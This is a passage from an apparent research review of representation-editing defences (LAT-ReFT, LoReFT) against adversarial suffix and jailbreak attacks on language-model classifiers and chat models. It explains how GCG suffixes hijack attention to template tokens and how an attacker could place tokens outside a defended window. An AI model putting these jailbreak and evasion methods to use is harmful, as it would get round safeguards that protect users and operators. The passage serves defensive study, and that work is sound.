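where sₜ is the change in token t's score. The first term in the bracket is the value path and the second is the attention-weight path. Take a token with a weight of 0.1 whose value changes by one unit, and whose clean value vector lies two units from o in the same direction. With no change in its score, it shifts the output by 0.1. If the score rises by 0.5, the shift doubles to 0.2, and if the score falls by 0.5, the two paths cancel. Evaluating this formula on a defended classifier would show how much leaks through each head, whether or not γ exceeds κ.

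### Theorem 2 and the shared suffix-window module

Theorem 2 covers the defence that He and colleagues recommend, in which one module edits all L positions of a suffix window. It assumes that the attacked tokens lie inside the window and that, after the edit, every hidden state in the window is within ε_LAT of its clean value. B_Q, B_K and B_V are upper limits on how far the three matrices can stretch a vector. Then

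‖ô − o‖ ≤ ε_LAT [ B_V + M_V L_α (B_Q + L B_K) ]

As before, the proof separates the difference into a value part and a weight part. Each value vector in the window is off by at most B_V ε_LAT, and the weighted average of these vectors has the same bound because the weights sum to 1. For the weight part, the query is off by at most B_Q ε_LAT and each of the L keys by at most B_K ε_LAT. The smoothness assumption limits how much these errors can change the weights, and M_V limits how much that change can affect the output.

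The theorem assumes the size of ε_LAT instead of deriving it. A module that does nothing also satisfies the theorem, with ε_LAT equal to the length of the largest perturbation, so the protection comes entirely from how far a trained module reduces ε_LAT below that length. If the attacker can perturb in any direction, a low-rank module can't reduce ε_LAT at all, because the whole perturbation can lie outside the subspace the module edits.

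The proof doesn't depend on joint training either. If a developer copied a last-token module to all L positions and it restored every state to within ε_LAT, Theorem 2 would still apply. The theorem is therefore no evidence that a module must be trained across the window to work there. Getting such evidence would require measuring how ε_LAT differs between a copied module and a jointly trained one.

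The theorem's assumption about the attack's location suits suffix attacks well. Even when a suffix attack enters several layers before the module, causal attention spreads it only towards the end of the text, so it stays inside the window. An attack at the front of a long review can spread to every later token, including hundreds outside the window, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

The limit also grows with the window. If B_Q and B_K are equal, extending the window from 1 token to 20 multiplies the weight part by 10.5 (from 2 units to 21). In the experiments on IMDB, however, longer windows resisted GCG better. The limit grows because the proof adds up the key errors as if all of them could have their full effect at once. If no score moves by more than s, the total change in the weights is at most s, however many tokens there are. A limit based on the largest score change would therefore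 not need the factor L.

To prove that a window beats a last-token defence in a particular head, one would need the lower limit in Corollary 1 to exceed the upper limit in Theorem 2. He and colleagues don't make this comparison. Take nine undefended tokens with equal pushes of length δ, a window of 20, and a head that meets the corollary's condition comfortably, with κ half of γ:

- With a perfect edit at T, the lower limit for the last-token defence is 9 × 0.5γ × δ = 4.5γδ.
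- The upper limit for the window is at least 19γε_LAT. The key errors contribute at least 20κ = 10γ to the factor multiplying ε_LAT, and B_V contributes at least 9γ, because γ is at most ‖W_V u‖/9.
- The first exceeds the second only if ε_LAT is below about 0.24δ.

The shared module would have to remove more than three quarters of the push's length at every attacked token and leave every clean token in the window almost undisturbed. A low-rank module can't do this for pushes in random directions. A trained module should do much better against the attacks it was trained on, but the theorems don't establish that it does well enough.

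### What one head and one layer leave out

He et al. state that moving from one head to many "only changes constants". This is right for the upper limit, because the disturbance across all heads is at most the sum of the disturbances in each. The lower limit doesn't carry over in the same way, because one head's disturbance can cancel another's. Castin et al. give only an upper limit for several heads and leave a finer estimate to future work.

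Different heads react differently to attacks. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares head activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on several kinds of input. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chat model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.) Many of the heads sensitive to harmful content stayed stable under attack, while fewer shifted, some towards lower activation and others towards higher. These are correlations and don't show that the shifts cancel, but they do show that one head's reaction is a poor predictor of the others'.

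The analysis also leaves out normalisation. Most current transformers rescale each hidden state before attention, as Castin and colleagues describe, so a push of a given length has less effect on a token whose hidden state is long. Like Proposition 1, the theorems are hard to apply to appended tokens, because those tokens have no clean state.

Later layers matter more, because undefended tokens keep their perturbations and every later attention layer can carry them to the last token again. The perturbations also spread to the tokens in between. Castin and colleagues measured how sensitive whole attention layers in BERT are to perturbations of their input. This sensitivity grew roughly with the fourth root of the text's length on real text, and with the square root on inputs designed to be fragile. The faster growth can occur when a large share of the tokens attend to the same one, so a single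 attacked token can disturb many others at once.

A disturbance in one head's output also doesn't determine the classifier's prediction. The later layers may shrink it, amplify it or move it into a direction that doesn't affect the classification head's output. We therefore can't conclude from Theorem 1 that an attack succeeds, or from Theorem 2 that it fails.

Neither theorem applies to a defence in the final layer, because no attention layer follows it. But by then the attack has had every layer above its entry point to reach the last token. He and colleagues suggest that this leaves a low-rank module too little room to remove it.

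LoReFT applies a linear map and adds a constant, and so does the classification head. Adding LoReFT at the final hidden state is therefore equivalent to refitting the head on frozen hidden states, apart from the model's final normalisation step. This can move the boundary between positive and negative reviews, but it can't change the computation that produced the states. If an attack has moved a negative review's final state to where positive reviews normally lie, no linear boundary will classify both correctly.

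### How adversarial suffixes act through attention

The theorems don't show whether real attacks depend on this kind of leakage. The most direct evidence comes from *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), which studied GCG jailbreak suffixes on chat models, mainly Gemma2-2B. Chat software adds a few fixed template tokens after the user's message, and the model begins its reply from the last of them. The attacker doesn't control these tokens, so a module that edits only the last one covers none of the attacked positions. The suffix can influence that last token only through attention.

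Ben-Tov and colleagues took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to the template tokens in every layer. Almost all of the attacks then failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other groups of tokens, such as the start of the reply, stopped them only occasionally. When the researchers wrote an agreeable opening for the model to continue, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes.

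They also ran the test in reverse. They took 300 pairs of prompts with the same harmful instruction, one a failed attack and one a success, and copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the success into the failure. This made the failed attack succeed in most cases. The attention outputs at the template tokens are therefore usually enough to produce the harmful reply, even when the prompt's suffix is weak.

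These results support the mechanism in Theorem 1 but don't establish a value for its lower limit, because blocking attention removes the value path and the attention-weight path together, and the researchers blocked it in all layers, whereas the theorem concerns one. The results also suggest that a defence need not edit the attacked tokens if it can intercept their influence at the tokens that receive it. A single ReFT module at the last token can't do this fully, because it acts at one layer and the layers above it keep bringing in information from the suffix. In one example that Ben-Tov and colleagues plot, the suffix dominates what the last token receives only after layer 15, so an edit before then would come too early.

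They tested a defence that acts on the flow itself. At each step it finds the 1% of contributions from user tokens to template tokens with the highest attention weights and reduces them to a tenth of their size. It needs no training:

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% |

Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The suffixes came from attacks on the undefended models, so an attacker who optimised against the defence might do better.

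There is also evidence specifically for the attention-weight path. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in chat models' hidden states that controls whether the model refuses. They then looked at eight attention heads that contribute strongly to this direction at the last token. An adversarial suffix drew these heads' attention away from the harmful instruction and towards itself, and their output along the direction fell. The suffix worked partly by displacing the instruction from the heads' attention, which an analysis with fixed attention weights would miss.

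The amount of attention an attack attracts is still a poor measure of its success. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) examines jailbreaks that wrap a harmful request in other text. The harmful wrappers consistently drew attention, but to the same extent whether or not the model complied. Scaling the outputs of selected attention heads by factors between 0.5 and 2 had weak and inconsistent effects, while removing those outputs reduced compliance. Ben-Tov and colleagues had more success with partial damping, but they reduced the strongest contributions by 90% and targeted individual links between tokens instead of whole heads.

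Attacks placed earlier in the prompt seem to affect the reply less directly. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares placing GCG tokens at the end and at the front of a harmful request. When the attack was at the end, the model's later layers attended strongly to the adversarial tokens while producing the reply. When it was at the front, the jailbreaks still succeeded, but attention in most layers stayed mainly on the original request. The adversarial tokens received more attention in the early layers.

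One explanation is that a prefix alters the hidden states of the request, which then affect the reply. Measuring only the direct link from the adversarial tokens to the last token would underestimate the effect of such an attack. In a classifier, a module that edited only the adversarial tokens would also act too late if the perturbation had already spread to the rest of the text.

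## Adversarial training experiments on text classifiers

He and colleagues attacked defended classifiers with real tokens and found that a wider window protected them much better than a last-token module did. The theorems don't establish this advantage for real classifiers. However, lengthening the window also changed the attack used in training, and they never applied a last-token module at other positions. The results are good evidence for this way of training a wider defence, but little evidence about whether a module trained at one position works at others.

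### Tasks, models and attacks

The set-up comes from Howe and colleagues, who studied how robustness changes with model size. They focused on classification partly because success is easy to define, as an attack either flips the label or doesn't. For free-form replies, they needed another language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

He and colleagues use three of the tasks. The classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative in IMDB, whether an email is spam in EnronSpam, and whether a user's password matches the system password in PasswordMatch. Howe and colleagues' PasswordMatch prompt includes an instruction to ignore anything after the user's password, where the adversarial tokens go.

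He et al. first fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 clean examples per task, which gave validation accuracies of 94.4% to 100%. They then froze each model's weights and trained a rank-64 module for robustness.

Both test attacks add ten tokens. GCG runs for ten rounds and tries 128 single-token swaps in each. It computes gradients through the ReFT module, so it attacks the defended classifier directly. RandomToken uses no gradients. It replaces all ten tokens with random ones up to 500 times and stops as soon as the label flips. He and colleagues ran each attack on 100 texts held out from fine-tuning.

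They calculate ASR as a share of all attacked texts, including any that the classifier already got wrong, so ASR can't exceed clean accuracy on those texts. For undefended Pythia on IMDB, both figures are 97%. If both were measured on the same reviews, GCG flipped every review that the classifier had got right.

Ten rounds is few, since GCG changes only one token per round. Howe and colleagues also used ten rounds against undefended models on these tasks, but used up to 128 against models trained to resist attack. They found that attack success rose smoothly with the computation used. The results of He and colleagues also suggest that ten rounds of GCG is far from the worst case. On IMDB, random suffixes (RandomToken) succeeded against the defended Qwen classifier more often than GCG did (38% against 26%), although GCG tried 1,280 candidate texts per review and RandomToken at most 500. He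 and colleagues suggest that random suffixes cover a broader range of perturbations than the module was trained on, and that these suffixes exploit a bias towards the positive label. The ASRs are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for judging how safe any of them is.

Howe and colleagues place the adversarial tokens before a closing "Answer:", so the attacker doesn't control the last token. It's unclear whether He and colleagues kept this ending, because they don't mention it and describe the tokens as appended to the original input. If they did, a last-token module would cover none of the ten adversarial tokens, while a 20-token window would still cover all of them. The last-token module would also train on the hidden states of a single recurring token, which would make it less likely to work at other tokens.

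### One training step

LAT had already worked on text classifiers. Casper and colleagues compared it with ordinary adversarial training and with training under random perturbations of the same size, on tasks that included text classification. They tried perturbing several layers and kept the one that worked best. At that layer, LAT usually gave the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness, so searching for worst-case perturbations had a benefit that adding random noise did not.

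LAT-ReFT keeps the search but trains only the module. For Pythia on IMDB, one training step goes as follows:

1. The frozen classifier, with the module active at layer 12, processes a batch of clean reviews. Suppose it gives the right label a probability of 0.95. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the clean loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.05.
2. The inner search takes eight PGD steps on the layer-4 hidden states of the last 20 tokens. Each step moves every coordinate a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss.
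3. The full classifier runs again with the finished perturbation at layer 4 and the module's edit at layer 12. If the right label's probability falls to 0.30, the adversarial loss is about 1.20.
4. The two losses have equal weight, so the total is 1.25. The optimiser adjusts R, W and b to lower it and leaves everything else alone.

The position setting in the paper's hyperparameter tables is almost certainly "l20", with the letter l for "last", although it looks like "120". He and colleagues state that they use a 20-token window on PasswordMatch, whose inputs are far too short for a window of 120. Their full-model LAT baseline also perturbs the last 20 tokens.

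To save computation, the standard version of LAT-ReFT runs the inner search on a copy of the model with 25% of its MLP neurons removed. On IMDB with Pythia, GCG succeeds against 33% of reviews when training uses this pruned copy and 26% when it uses the full model. The success rate for the 20-token window in the position experiments is also 26%, so those experiments seem to use the full model.

### Widening the window from 1 to 20 tokens

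In the main position experiment, He and colleagues trained modules at layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B on IMDB, for suffix windows of different lengths, and attacked each with GCG. With no defence, GCG succeeded on 97% of reviews. A module at only the last token cut this to 61%, and a module shared across the last 20 tokens cut it to 26%. Clean accuracy didn't change with window length.

These differences are much larger than sampling error. With 100 texts, a success rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/100), which is 4.9 percentage points at 61% and 4.4 at 26%. The standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 4.4²) = 6.6 points, so the 35-point gap has a 95% interval of about 22 to 48 points. This assumes the two runs used separate samples. He and colleagues probably attacked the same reviews in both, which would likely make the sampling uncertainty smaller.

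The last-token module therefore helps considerably, even though it leaves most or all of the adversarial tokens unedited. It lowers ASR by 36 points, compared with 71 for the full window. But an ASR of 61% is still poor for a two-class problem. If half the reviews were positive, a classifier that answered "positive" for every review with a strange suffix would get only about 50% wrong.

RandomToken's ASR, by contrast, was already low with the last-token module and changed little as the window grew. He and colleagues suggest that random tokens rarely produce perturbations that align and leak together into the last token. Unlike random search, GCG also uses gradients that take the module into account and can lead it to whatever the module fails to correct. In this experiment, window length mattered mainly against an attacker who could optimise against the defence.

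The reason the longer window works is less clear. In He and colleagues' method, the training attack can perturb only the positions that the module edits, so the last-token module trains against perturbations at the last token only. At layer 4, such a perturbation can't spread to earlier tokens, and no disturbance reaches the last token from them. In the GCG test, by contrast, attention carries the effects of other adversarial tokens to the last token before layer 12, where the module acts. The 20-token module is trained against that kind of disturbance, so it may do better even at the last token.

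The pruning experiments show how much the training attack can matter. He and colleagues removed 50% of the MLP neurons from the copy used for the inner search, which made the training attacks worse. ASR on IMDB rose from 26% to 89%, so most of the protection was lost, even though the test attack and the window of positions that the module covered stayed the same.

*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* reports that attack success rate rose with the ratio √(suffix length in the attack) ÷ (suffix length in training). For a ten-token attack, the ratio is 3.2 after training on one-token suffixes and 0.16 after training on 20-token suffixes. These experiments used adversarial suffixes in chat models, so the formula may not apply to latent perturbations in classifiers. Still, the result suggests that a longer training attack could explain part of the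 35-point gain.

Separating these effects requires varying the training attack, the module's training positions and its positions in use one at a time:

| Positions attacked in training | Positions where the module trains | Positions where it acts in the test | GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Last | Last | 61% |
| Last 20 | Last 20 | Last 20 | 26% |
| Last 20 | Last | Last | Not reported |
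| Last | Last | Last 20 | Not reported |

Training a last-token module against the 20-token attack would show how much of the gain comes from better training. If the attack success rate fell to around 26%, the extra defended positions would be unnecessary. If it stayed near 61%, those positions would account for most of the improvement.

The final row, with the last-token module copied unchanged, would test whether the module transfers. An ASR well below 61%, with clean accuracy intact, would show that the copies help. An ASR of about 61% would suggest that they do little, and a drop in clean accuracy would mean that they damage ordinary text. Without this run, the paper has no direct experimental evidence that a last-token module "does not transfer".

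In the 20-token experiment, the same R, W and b worked at 20 neighbouring positions without a visible loss of clean accuracy, so the hidden states there aren't so different that each position needs its own module. But the shared module was trained on 20 hidden states per review. A module trained on the last one alone might work only at that position.

### Attacks placed earlier in the text

He and colleagues also kept the 20-token window and moved the adversarial tokens. They placed them at the end of the review, 90% of the way through it (an infix attack) or at the front. The model was again Pythia-1.4B on IMDB. The intervals below use the same calculation as before:

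| Place of the ten tokens | Success without defence | Success with the window | Reduction in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 97% | 26% | 71 (62 to 80) |
| 90% of the way through | 58% | 34% | 24 (11 to 37) |
| Front | 26% | 24% | 2 (−10 to 14) |

The window prevented about 73% of the successful attacks at the end, 41% at the infix position, and two out of 26 at the prefix position. He and colleagues count both the infix and the prefix results as evidence of partial protection. The infix result supports this, but the prefix result could easily be chance.

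Even the infix result mixes attacks inside and outside the window. In a 300-token review, the adversarial tokens occupy positions 271 to 280 and the window begins at 291, so it covers none of them. In a 150-token review, they occupy positions 136 to 145 and the window begins at 141, so it covers five. By this arithmetic, the window covers at least one adversarial token in every review shorter than 200 tokens. The experiment uses IMDB reviews of at least 100 tokens, and He and colleagues don't report results by length. Restricting the test to reviews of 200 tokens or more would show how much a module helps against attacks outside its window.

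The front position is hard to assess because the attack is weak there even without a defence. Ten rounds of GCG flipped the undefended model's predictions on only about a quarter of the reviews, which left little for a defence to prevent. A longer GCG run might succeed more often against the undefended model and give a clearer test of the window.

Howe and colleagues ran a similar test on models after training all their weights against suffix attacks. On the spam task, larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the adversarial tokens were placed 90% of the way through the text. Smaller models improved more slowly with training, and some stopped improving. No size reliably resisted attacks at the front, but that test used only one random seed because it required a lot of compute.

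Full training can change how a model processes every token, so the failure at the front can't come from a module that was switched off there. It more likely comes from training on attacks in only one place. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a post by the nonprofit FAR.AI on an earlier stage of the same project, suggests that a large model may learn to ignore the final ten tokens when they look suspicious, which wouldn't help against adversarial tokens at the front. Extending a ReFT module to the whole review might likewise fail unless the training attack also covered the whole review.

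Model size is another reason for caution. He and colleagues ran their window-length and attack-position tests only on Pythia-1.4B. In Howe and colleagues' work, larger models were more robust to an attack moved to a different position, so the results for Llama-3.1-8B could differ.

### How layer and rank limit a 20-token window

A module that covers the adversarial tokens can still fail if it acts in the wrong layer. He and colleagues kept the window at 20 tokens and placed the module early, in the middle or late in Pythia. GCG succeeded much more often with the late module than with the other two. RandomToken showed the same pattern with lower success rates, and clean accuracy stayed high for all three placements.

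He and colleagues' explanation is that the attack has already spread by then, but position may also matter. A very late 20-token module works much like a last-token module, because few attention layers remain to carry the other 19 edits to the last token. One of the paper's illustrations compares a last-token module in the last layer with a window placed earlier in the model, but it is limited evidence about position because depth changes too. The comparison of window lengths at layer 12 is better evidence.

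Rank had an even larger effect. On Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues kept the other settings fixed and varied only the number of directions that the module could edit:

| Rank | GCG success on IMDB | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 97% | 98% |
| 4 | 94% | 98% |
| 16 | 87% | 97% |
| 32 | 56% | 98% |
| 64 | 15% | 98% |

At rank 4, the module edits every adversarial token but gives no measurable protection. The difference from the undefended model is 3 points (95% interval −3 to 9). The attack succeeds on 56% of reviews at rank 32 and 15% at rank 64, a drop far larger than sampling error would explain (interval 29 to 53 points). The success rate shows no sign of levelling off, so a higher rank might protect even better.

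These results fit the out-of-subspace error in Proposition 1. They also mean that a low-rank module could fail at earlier tokens in a future transfer test because of its rank, so the test would need a control run at the last token with the same rank. He and colleagues varied rank only for the shared window, so we don't know what rank a last-token module needs.

Where He and colleagues give the figures, neither ablation changed clean accuracy by more than about a point. A module can therefore preserve accuracy on ordinary reviews and still be almost useless against an attack, so high clean accuracy, though necessary, isn't evidence of a good defence.

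### Full LAT and the other tasks

He and colleagues compared LAT-ReFT with full LAT, which trains all the model's weights, and with R2D2, which trains all of them on real GCG suffixes. These are the GCG success rates, with LAT-ReFT trained on the pruned copy:

| Task and model | No defence | R2D2 | Full LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 2% | 15% |
| IMDB, Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 10% | 26% |
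| IMDB, Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 14% | 33% |
| EnronSpam, Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 11% | 29% | 8% |
| PasswordMatch, Pythia-1.4B | 92% | 4% | 88% | 52% |

On IMDB, full LAT was more robust than LAT-ReFT with every model. Its advantage was 13 points on Llama (95% interval roughly 5 to 21), 16 on Qwen and 19 on Pythia. However, LAT-ReFT trains far fewer parameters and uses 29.6% less computation per step on average.

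Both methods perturb the last 20 tokens in training, so the choice of attacked positions doesn't explain the gap. Full LAT can change how the model processes every token in every layer, while the module can change only 64 directions at 20 positions in one layer. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of position from that of capacity. The two methods also use different steps in the inner search, and He and colleagues report full LAT's results at the best layer and perturbation radius from a sweep.

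On EnronSpam the order is reversed, and LAT-ReFT has an ASR of 8%, against 29% for full LAT. The 21-point difference is outside sampling error (interval 11 to 31 points). But the advantage depends on using a pruned copy of the model for the inner search. When He and colleagues used the full model instead, LAT-ReFT's ASR was 26%, which is indistinguishable from full LAT's. They suggest that pruning removed noisy neurons and gave the search a cleaner direction. On IMDB, the same amount of pruning raised the measured ASR by 7 points, which could be due to chance (interval −6 to 20). The EnronSpam result is therefore weak evidence that restricting the defence to a window is an advantage in itself.

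PasswordMatch is a harder test of coverage. The attacked inputs have only 22 to 30 tokens. The window covers all ten adversarial tokens and about ten of the original ones, but GCG still succeeds on 52% of inputs. Against full LAT, it succeeds on 88%. He et al. conclude that latent training transfers poorly to real suffixes that are about as long as the prompt.

The 4% for R2D2 suggests that a defence is possible when training uses real adversarial tokens. But that figure may make R2D2 look more effective than it is. He et al. write that its training attacks come from the same split as the evaluation texts.

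RandomToken also succeeds on exactly 52% of PasswordMatch inputs under LAT-ReFT. One possible explanation is that an unfamiliar suffix pushes the classifier towards the same answer whatever the passwords are. If the two labels are about equally common, about half the answers would then be wrong, and gradients would help the attacker little. A breakdown by label would show whether this explanation is right, but the paper doesn't include one.

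### Random variation and untested attackers

The intervals above account for the choice of 100 texts but not for variation between training runs. He and colleagues give one value per configuration, with no spread across random seeds. Howe and colleagues evaluated 500 texts and usually trained at least three versions of each classifier. According to *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, the random seed and the exact pretraining checkpoint can affect an undefended model's robustness more than doubling its size does, and sometimes more than increasing its size tenfold.

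Adversarial training made the trends in that project more regular, so random variation in training may matter less for defended models. A 35-point effect of window length would probably persist with a different random seed, but differences of 5 or 10 points between single runs deserve little confidence. No replication or follow-up of the LAT-ReFT experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

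He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who knows which positions or layer the module defends. GCG's gradients pass through the module, but the experimenters fix where the adversarial tokens go. An attacker could simply append ten adversarial tokens followed by 20 harmless ones. The adversarial tokens would then lie just outside a 20-token window but could still influence the last token through attention. The infix result suggests the window would stop some of these attacks, but an attacker could also use more than ten rounds or choose the best of several positions. He and colleagues propose selecting the defended positions adaptively as future work.

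He and colleagues also limit their robustness claims to classifiers. Sheshadri and colleagues have applied LAT to chat models, but He and colleagues haven't tested LAT-ReFT on generated text. During generation, each new token becomes the last one, so a developer would have to decide whether to keep the module at the end of the prompt or move it along with the reply. If it moved, it would edit hidden states unlike those of a finished review.

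## Fine-tuning at restricted positions without an attacker

Developers train most ReFT modules to make a model better at maths problems or at following instructions, not to resist attacks. Experiments with these modules can show how much an edit at a few positions achieves and whether one function can serve several positions, but they don't test robustness, because no attacker searches for inputs that defeat the module. He and colleagues' rank-4 module, for example, stayed accurate on clean reviews but gave no measurable protection against GCG.

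### Position counts and tying in the original experiments

*ReFT* treats the number of edited tokens at each end of the prompt as a setting to tune. For maths and commonsense tasks, the researchers tried between one and eleven tokens at each end, tuning on LLaMA-7B with 300 held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions.

In an appendix, they advise editing several tokens. They write that editing a single token, such as the first or the last, was "always less optimal", though editing too many can slow training. They publish no scores for this comparison. A further appendix on tuning covers only training length and a comparison with another fine-tuning method.

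"Always" overstates the paper's own results. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the researchers chose settings separately for each combination of eight tasks, two sizes of the RoBERTa model and two kinds of module. In 8 of these 32 cases, the best setting edited only the first token. RoBERTa's attention runs in both directions and its classification head reads the first token, so that token has the same role as the last token in He and colleagues' classifiers. Editing only the token that the head reads may therefore be enough for some tasks. However, the researchers also varied the learning rate and other settings, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

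Ordinary fine-tuning has no adversarial tokens, so when editing extra positions helps there, the gain can't come from covering them. Each extra edit gives the module another way to affect the output through attention, and it adds no parameters if the positions share a module. The same benefit might explain part of the improvement that He and colleagues saw when they widened their window from 1 to 20 tokens.

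The appendix also recommends tying modules as much as possible. Even without tying, each module in the experiments seems to have covered several positions. The appendix reports that tying the start and end of the prompt halves the number of parameters, which fits two modules per layer, one for all the tokens at the start and one for all those at the end. If each of the seven tokens at each end had its own module, tying them all would cut the number to a fourteenth.

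The GLUE results suggest the same thing. The researchers list all their GLUE modules as untied, with 1 to 11 edited tokens depending on the task, yet they report training 0.015% of RoBERTa-base's parameters. That matches a single rank-1 module in each of the 12 layers (2 × 768 × 12 = 18,432 of about 125 million parameters). Eleven separate modules per layer would require training about 0.16%.

The best LoReFT setting on GSM8K was tied, meaning that one function edited tokens at both the start and the end of the prompt. With the same settings, LoReFT averaged 81.8% on eight commonsense tasks with Llama-2-7B, compared with 77.6% for LoRA, a standard method that trains small low-rank additions to a model's weight matrices. The edited tokens included the first, where Sun and colleagues found huge hidden-state values in this model. So one function can work at very different positions when it is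 trained at all of them.

Training at one end might still not have been enough. Suppose the module should set a coordinate to 2 at the last token and to −1 at the first, and that another coordinate, z, is 1 at last tokens and 0 at first tokens. A tied module could learn the rule "write 3z − 1", which is right at both ends. A module trained only at the last token could just as well learn "write 2", which would be wrong by 3 at the first token. Both rules have the same training loss at the last token, so that loss doesn't favour the one that transfers.

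### A single edit that reproduces 2,048 tokens

The memorisation test in *ReFT* shows how far the effect of one edit can reach. The researchers trained a module to make LLaMA-7B continue a short, meaningless prompt, "ALIC#ID1->", with the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The module edited the representation of only the last prompt token, in one layer.

They also simplified LoReFT. They set the rank to 1 and removed Wh, which leaves

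Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(b − Rh)

This module overwrites one coordinate with a constant. It has 4,097 trained parameters, 4,096 in R and one in b. After 1,000 training epochs, LLaMA-7B could reproduce 2,048 tokens of the book without an error with the module in most of the layers tested. Recovery fell sharply beyond that length. LLaMA-13B managed up to 2,560 tokens.

The edit acts once, at the end of the prompt, but every generated token can attend to the edited position in the layers above. This downstream influence can therefore affect the output some 2,000 positions later. The researchers applied R and b only at the token position where they had trained them, so the test provides no evidence that the module transfers to other positions. The prompt never changed, so the module didn't have to handle different hidden states at its own position either.

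The edit also didn't have to encode the whole text, because the models had probably seen the book in pretraining and each generated passage helps predict the next. Recovery was much worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the book's words. With random tokens, both models recovered sequences of at most 128 tokens. This limit better indicates how much the edit itself can encode, since earlier random tokens give little help in predicting later ones.

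Researchers can also measure downstream influence without training an edit, by copying hidden states from one model into another. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses this method to find where fine-tuning improves a model's judgement of statements. It reports d′, which measures how well a model's answers separate two classes of statement. The base version of OLMo 2 scored 0.63 and the fine-tuned version scored 3.20. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-16 states into the base model, only at the tokens after the statement, raised the base model's score to 3.26.

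States from earlier in the prompt could also produce much of the effect. In OLMo 2, copying only the layer 12 states at the statement's own tokens into the base model produced 82% of the improvement. In a second model, Apertus, the improvement arose at the cue for the answer instead. The best place for an edit may therefore differ between models, even on the same task. Each copied state went back to its original position, so these results also show the influence of particular positions, not transfer between positions.

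### Adapters that act only on the prompt

Lanpouthakoun, Arora and colleagues (2026) study restricted positions on a larger scale in *PreFT*. They train adapters (small additions to a frozen model) that act on the prompt and switch off while the model writes its reply.

A company might serve hundreds of personalised adapters on one model, and applying them only to the prompt makes this faster. The model processes prompt tokens in parallel, so applying an adapter to them adds little time. It generates the reply one token at a time, and loading a different adapter for each user slows this down. With 512 adapters on Llama-3.1-70B, prompt-only ReFT processed 1.9 times as many tokens per second as ordinary LoRA.

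If the prompt has p tokens and the reply has m, a prompt-only adapter acts at positions 1 to p and an all-position adapter at 1 to p + m. The prompt-only adapter can still influence the reply, because the model stores keys and values for the prompt tokens and the reply tokens attend to them. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues mainly tested LoRA and DiReFT, a simpler relative of LoReFT:

Φ(h) = h + Bᵀ(Ah + b)

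DiReFT drops the requirement that the rows be orthonormal and doesn't subtract the old coordinates. Each layer has one module, which acts on every prompt token. A prompt-only module therefore acts on all the text that a user or attacker supplies, though it wasn't trained or tested against attacks.

They first compared the loss on held-out examples from Tülu-3, an instruction-tuning dataset. These are the values for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct at rank 16, with each adapter at its best learning rate:

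| Adapter | Loss, prompt only | Loss, all positions |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.816 | 0.790 |
| LoReFT | 0.827 | 0.812 |
| DiReFT | 0.824 | 0.809 |

The prompt-only loss is higher for all three. According to the paper's abstract, a higher rank can compensate for leaving the reply tokens unedited, but on this model it didn't do so fully. Prompt-only DiReFT's loss never fell below 0.822, even at rank 256, while all-position DiReFT reached 0.818 at rank 4. Prompt-only LoRA had a higher loss at rank 64 (0.815) than all-position LoRA at rank 1 (0.805).

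The differences in accuracy were less consistent. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on Tülu-3 and measured its combined accuracy on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge and maths:

| Adapter | Accuracy, prompt only | Accuracy, all positions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.85% | 13.85% |
| DiReFT, rank 1 | 48.85% | 46.41% |
| DiReFT, rank 16 | 49.29% | 52.72% |
| DiReFT, rank 64 | 50.61% | 52.25% |
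| LoRA, rank 64 | 49.55% | 49.66% |

At rank 16, prompt-only DiReFT improved performance by 35.4 points, about 91% of the 38.9-point improvement from all-position DiReFT. Across 16 comparisons on two models, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between prompt-only and all-position training (p = 0.083), but this isn't evidence that the two are equal. On the 8B model, prompt-only training did worse in seven of eight comparisons, and the average difference was about 1.5 points. With reinforcement learning on maths and coding tasks, the average gap was 2.0 points and statistically significant (p = 0.014).

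Editing representations in the prompt can therefore provide most of the benefit of fine-tuning, because those edits influence later tokens. But each adapter ran only at the positions where it was trained, so the gap measures the added benefit of editing the reply as well, not how well an adapter transfers to other positions.

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues also changed the starting values to W = R and b = 0, so an untrained module leaves the model unchanged. The original LoReFT started from random values of W, so an untrained module disturbed the model at every position it edited. This might be one reason why the first ReFT experiments ran into trouble with large numbers of positions.

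Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that steering vectors trained for a few prompt tokens perform better on a standard benchmark than vectors applied to the whole sequence.

### Whether a prompt edit lasts through a long reply

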